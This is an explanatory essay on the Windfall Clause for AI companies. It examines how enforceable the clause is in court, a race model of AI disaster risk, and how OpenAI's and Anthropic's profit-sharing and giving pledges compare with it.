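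The directors would have a better defence if the court looked at the share of profits instead of the amount. In the example, the company owes 9.8% of its profits, just under the 10% guideline, and this share is the same whether the windfall is likely or remote. Under the illustrative Windfall Function, the share exceeds 10% once profits reach about 1.9% of gross world product. So a Delaware court might accept the smaller windfall payments as reasonable even with hindsight, although taxable income differs from accounting profit.

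### How a company could escape

All of this protects the Clause from shareholders, but the company itself may want to get out of it. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised this problem in 2020, in a critique that O'Keefe (2022) posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike argued that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion would be rational to spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the Clause for a single year. The people who draft the Clause have to work long before there is any windfall. If they spend $10 million on it, the company could later spend a million times as much to escape it.

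Leike doubted that any court system had ever dealt with such a mismatch in resources. In the "McLibel" case in Britain, two activists spent about £30,000 defending themselves against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million dollars, but even that was less than a thousand times as much.

Leike's $10 trillion is too high for the 2020 proposal. Under its illustrative schedule, a company that made $11 trillion in the world economy projected for 2060 would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. The incentive is still enormous, so a better reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. After a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars may not change a judge's mind. The distributor would not be limited to its original budget either, since O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the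 company pay the distributor's legal fees.

A company could also try to move the profits out of reach by selling its valuable AI technology to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would itself count as profit, so the seller's shareholders would lose by accepting less than the technology was worth. But Will Greenman, commenting on Bridge's work, described a sale that would reduce this loss. The company sells a promising business unit to an unbound company in exchange for shares, and passes those shares on to its own shareholders. They then lose much less from a low price because they own part of the buyer. If few people yet know how valuable the unit is, the distributor has to persuade a judge that the unit will soon earn more than 1% of the world's output.

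How well damages work depends on when the company breaks the agreement. If it has already booked its windfall and refuses to pay, damages work well enough, because the court can order it to pay what it owes. If it breaks the agreement before the profits arrive, the court has to value the chance of a windfall, and Bridge expects it to discount the sum. English courts ignore losses they consider "remote speculation". The distributor would do better with specific performance, a court order to do what the company promised, but courts often refuse one when they think money is an adequate substitute.

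A company might then calculate that breaking the promise was cheaper than keeping it. Suppose it owes $488 billion and expects a 40% chance that a court will make it pay in full. If it refuses, its expected payment is $195 billion, nearly $300 billion less than it owes, before counting legal fees and any damage to its reputation.

Bridge suggests that the company promise shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand those over. A distributor that already held shares would also receive its part of any spin-off like the one Greenman described. A right to receive shares only after the windfall would not give it the same protection unless the contract covered spin-offs. But creating a new class of shares in a Delaware company can require a shareholder vote, so directors could not always make this promise on their own.

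None of these measures would help if the company had become more powerful than the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company with a windfall could bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing a country with strong courts and giving the distributor part-ownership of the company and access to any AI the company could use against it in a lawsuit. They accept that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. The Clause is therefore most likely to work for a company that is very rich but still has to obey the courts.

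### A model of the race

If courts cannot be relied on, it matters whether companies would want to keep the promise anyway. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, using a model of companies racing to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. Each company has some level of capability and chooses its level of safety. Safety slows it down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

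In the model, how recklessly companies race depends on their enmity, or how much they mind losing. If enmity is 0.5, a company considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. When companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose that two such companies have both promised to donate half of the prize, and that they value a donated dollar at 70 cents. Winning is worth 0.85 to each of them, because the winner keeps half and values the other half at 0.35. Losing is worth 0.6, because the loser values the rival's half at 0.25 and the donation at 0.35. The loser now gets 29% less than the winner instead of 50% less, so the leader has less reason to take risks. Its safety rises to 0.68, and the chance of disaster falls to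 32%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58, and its rival's from 0.20 to 0.41.

In the model, the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. A company that signs alone therefore owes nothing, and each company need only decide whether it prefers a race in which everyone has promised. Bova and colleagues find that companies often do, even if they must promise the whole prize, and that they have more reason to sign as the race becomes more dangerous. In their standard example with two companies, the chance of disaster without a Clause is 23%, and the companies will promise everything if they value a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more. With five companies, the chance of disaster rises to 45% and the threshold falls to 33 cents.

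These large gains depend on companies promising a large share of their profits. The 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues would take about 10% of profits in its main example. In the two-company model, again with donations worth 70 cents on the dollar, that share lowers the chance of disaster only from 23% to 21%. The money from a Clause of this size might still do a lot of good, but in this model the Clause would hardly slow the race.

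The gains also depend on who controls the donations. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that managers would in practice decide where the money went. A rival chief executive might then fear losing the race even more, because the winner would have a vast budget for its own political causes. A commenter replied that the 2020 report would send the money to a body outside the company's control. The essayist answered that no company was known to have set up such a body, and proposed that companies agree on the same beneficiaries in advance. This is a problem for the Giving Pledge as a precedent, because it lets billionaires choose their own causes. That freedom makes the pledge easier to sign, but in an AI race it could make rivals trust the promise less.

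Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would have no incentive to leave once they learned who was ahead, although the winner might want to renegotiate for a smaller share. Their own equations do not support so strong a conclusion. A leader that is far enough ahead can be safe without any Clause, and then the promise only costs it money. In the standard example, if two companies have promised everything and value donations at 70 cents on the dollar, the leader would do better without the Clause in about 68% of races. With five companies, leads are usually smaller and the figure is 38%. The companies that are behind would want to keep the Clause, but they do not expect to be the ones paying.

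The model also ends when a company wins the race, and it assumes that the winner then pays. It therefore leaves out the situation that worried Leike, in which the race is over and the winner has nothing left to gain from its rivals' caution. Bova and colleagues recognise that companies must trust one another to pay, and argue that the benefits of a safer race give them a strong reason to find a way to commit themselves. This is a good reason to sign a contract before the race is decided, but it doesn't make the contract enforceable.

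## What AI companies and their founders have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the public part of the value they create. Their promises are closer precedents for the Windfall Clause than the Giving Pledge is, because AI companies or their founders made them before most of the money existed. OpenAI's promise is older, and the company has already replaced it once.

### OpenAI's profit cap and foundation

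When OpenAI created a company to take in outside investors in 2019, it capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most a hundred times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. All profits above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company, which made this stricter than the Windfall Clause, whose illustrative top rate is 50%.

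The cap lasted six years, until OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake in the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, which is consistent with a company valuation of $500 billion. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that OpenAI was worth $750 billion by January 2026. At that valuation, the same stake would be worth $195 billion.

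Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. To compare the two arrangements, suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take a total of $1 trillion (an invented figure).

| Total that OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
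| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stake leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse off if OpenAI earns a windfall. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The warrant restores some of the windfall promise, but when OpenAI announced the deal, it did not say how many shares the warrant covers.

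Unlike the Giving Pledge, OpenAI's promise was one that public officials had the power to enforce. State attorneys general supervise charities' assets, and those of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring before it went ahead. Their conditions included that the Foundation keep the power to appoint the company's directors, and that the directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. They did not require OpenAI to keep the cap. The promise was therefore changed despite its legal backing, before any money had been paid under it, and when the people who wanted the change were already worth far more than in 2019.

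The Foundation has said it will spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society against risks from AI, without giving a deadline. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, came to $40.5 million.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). In November, Anthropic set the price for its stock-market listing at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which made the founders' holdings worth about $140 billion and the pledge about $112 billion.

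The pledge's dollar value has grown very quickly. In January, *Forbes* estimated that each founder was worth $3.7 billion, as Fore reported, so 80% of the seven fortunes was about $21 billion. The increase doesn't make this pledge harder to keep the way rising wealth has for the Giving Pledge's signers, because a founder who promises four of every five shares can hand them over at any price, and a gift made early counts as much as one made later.

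In January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of giving away 80% of the founders' wealth. The share prospectus, however, refers to 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic", which would leave out whatever else they own.

No set event triggers payment, and the prospectus leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds. The founders also can't sell most of their shares yet. Canelakes reports that their lockup, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell, lasts up to a year, though some shares may be released after about six months. It is therefore too early to blame them for not having paid. The first gift may be small and conventional, since the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children, according to AsiaOne's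 *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, want the founders to make the pledge legally binding. They point to Giving Pledge signers who died without giving away half their wealth. One suggests that signers of such pledges at least write the gift into a will when they sign, although a will can be changed later. That person concedes that some donors' intentions and finances are too complicated for a binding contract.

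The founders could avoid much of that difficulty by giving the shares irrevocably to a charitable fund and choosing the final recipients later. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife Cari Tuna did something similar in 2025, when they moved their large Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, AsiaOne reports.

Anthropic's founders would also lose little control by giving up their shares. Through a company of their own, they hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A founder remains a member of that company by keeping 2% of the ordinary voting shares he or she held at the listing, according to Sataua. The founders could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still have a vote in how the special share is used. To justify keeping the pledge revocable, they would need a reason other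 than the one founders elsewhere often give, that they need their shares to protect the company's mission. They might, for example, want to see how AI develops before choosing what to fund.

### The employees' donations

Anthropic's employees have made firmer promises. About half of them pledge shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. The match averages 2.3 to 1, so longer-serving staff seem to have pledged most of the stock.

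At least some of these pledges are binding. One employee has publicly described a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charities, the most the company would match. Employees also can't take back shares that have reached a donor-advised fund. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic recorded $541 million of expenses for the match in 2025, about 4% of its operating costs, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the prospectus with the company's announcements. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats the donations as a cost that investors would bear. Investors bought into the listing anyway, which is mild evidence for the Windfall Clause because it shows that a company can disclose a large charitable commitment and still raise money from investors.

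The match is also the closest of these commitments to a tested method. It gives employees a strong reason to commit early, because charity can receive four shares for each one an employee gives up. Signers of the Giving Pledge get only recognition, and the founders get no match for their pledge.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic itself has made the promise that most resembles the Windfall Clause. It has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers affected by AI.

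The board may also add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises by 50%, starting from the offer price. The first milestone would be $124.50. Token Runner reports that the price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. On 23 November the shares closed at $87.64.

Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, passes three milestones, and adds the full 2% each time. It would then be worth about $5.1 trillion, and the fund would own 11% of it, or $557 billion. The fund would have received 11% of the first increase in the company's value, 13% of the second, and 15% of the third. These shares rise like the brackets of the Windfall Function, but they are based on market value instead of profit.

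That choice of measure matters because a promise of shares can start paying out before the expected windfall arrives. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so its annual profit must be far below the roughly $120 billion at which payments under the Windfall Function begin. It would owe nothing under the profit-based Clause, although investors already value it at $1.5 trillion.

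However, the fund lacks the outside owner and the duty to issue shares that would make a share-based Windfall Clause binding. Anthropic owns its fund outright, and its board decides whether to add anything. According to Token Runner, the prospectus doesn't count the fund's shares as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. Anthropic has in effect set aside some of its own stock. Other shareholders lose part of their claim on the company only when the fund sells those shares or gives them away, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for either.

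Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting contributions from its founders, employees and fund. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so their pledge makes up about 8 percentage points, and the fund adds another 5. *TechCrunch*'s estimate of the employee donations and match adds just under 5 more. The total is nearly 18%, close to the company's figure, but almost half of it depends on the pledge by the seven founders, which they can withdraw.

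### The promises side by side

| Promise | What triggers payment | Who controls the money | Who could enforce it | What it has paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | Returns above the cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | The nonprofit; attorneys general | Nothing before OpenAI replaced it |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | None; the Foundation decides when to spend | The Foundation's board | Attorneys general | Grants began in 2025 |
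| Anthropic founders' 80% | None | Each founder | Nobody | Little so far; most shares are locked up |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and match | The employee's donation | Employees, often through donor-advised funds | Recipients of binding pledges | $541 million in match expenses in 2025; most shares locked up |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None for the first 5%; share-price milestones and a board vote for more | Anthropic's board | No outside beneficiary | No distributions announced |

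Several leaders of other AI companies have signed the Giving Pledge, including Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Sam Altman signed in 2024. These pledges cover the signers' own money and do not commit their companies to give anything. Google itself promised 1% in 2004, but that promise was much smaller and was unrelated to AI.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, according to AsiaOne. That money may not all be given. In the same article, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of danger and promise around AI to make AI donors give with more urgency.

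### Who decides where the money goes

The EA Forum essay on race dynamics objected that executives would in practice control the donations. That objection applies at least partly to every promise by OpenAI and Anthropic, but to some more than others.

The founders' pledge is the most exposed, since each founder picks the causes. The Public Benefit Fund is somewhat better protected. Anthropic's board controls it for now, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect a majority of that board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Trust's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over that duty, so a displaced worker who hoped for money from the fund could not.

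Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which addresses part of the concern raised in the essay. Token Runner points out that this promise appears in the company's announcement but not in the prospectus. The promise also doesn't cover the company's other money. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and could keep giving to it while the fund pays for causes the company might otherwise have supported itself.

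OpenAI's money is in a separate charity, as the 2020 proposal would require, but when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's wealth is also mostly OpenAI shares, so if it used its power over the board to delay a profitable but dangerous product, it would reduce its own ability to give. Anthropic's fund and its employees' chosen charities have a milder version of this conflict, because they too will have more to spend if the company does well. A distributor paid in cash would have less of this problem, though it would still gain from higher profits.

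The choice of causes has already become a political issue. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, responded to Anthropic's fund by attacking the founders' views on charity, including a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared the badness of an adult's death with an infant's. The attack suggests that people who distrust the donors will discount a promise that lets the donors choose the causes. The essay's proposal that companies agree on beneficiaries in advance would help, and so would a distributor that the companies don't run. Because Budowich was not a business rival, his attack isn't direct evidence that the fund would worsen a race.

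### Taxes and earlier sharing

Governments could avoid relying on donors' discretion by taxing the gains. A tax doesn't need the company's consent, and voters have at least some say in how the money is spent. The Institute for Policy Studies, whose researchers compiled the Giving Pledge's record, favours this approach. O'Keefe and colleagues, who also support public solutions, see the Clause as something companies can adopt in the meantime.

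The Anthropic founders' pledge shows how giving and taxation can compete. If the founders lived in California and sold all of their shares at the offer price, they would owe roughly 37% of the gain in federal and state taxes, or about $52 billion. The pledge is worth $112 billion, more than twice as much. But American donors who give shares to charity generally pay no tax on the gain, so about $42 billion of the pledge would have gone to the public in taxes if the founders had sold those shares instead. The pledge compares better if they would never have sold, because US income tax on the gain disappears when the owner dies. In either case, the public can't enforce the pledge, though it could have enforced the possible tax claim it gives up.

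The case for a private promise is stronger when the aim is to help people in other countries. An American tax goes to the American government, while a distributor could send money to countries that have no AI companies to tax. The Windfall Clause as designed has this advantage, but the promises companies have made so far do not, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has committed a fixed share to people outside the United States.

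Saffron Huang, who works at Anthropic, and the researcher Sam Manning would rather spread the gains from AI before they concentrate in a few companies than collect them from the winners afterwards. People who already own part of the gains don't have to rely on a government or a company to hand them over later, as they would with taxes or donations. But the gains have to be spread early, when nobody knows which companies will matter. Anthropic's fund could do this, because the prospectus allows the board to give away the shares themselves as well as the money from selling them. People who received shares now would own part of any future windfall, even if the board later changed its mind.
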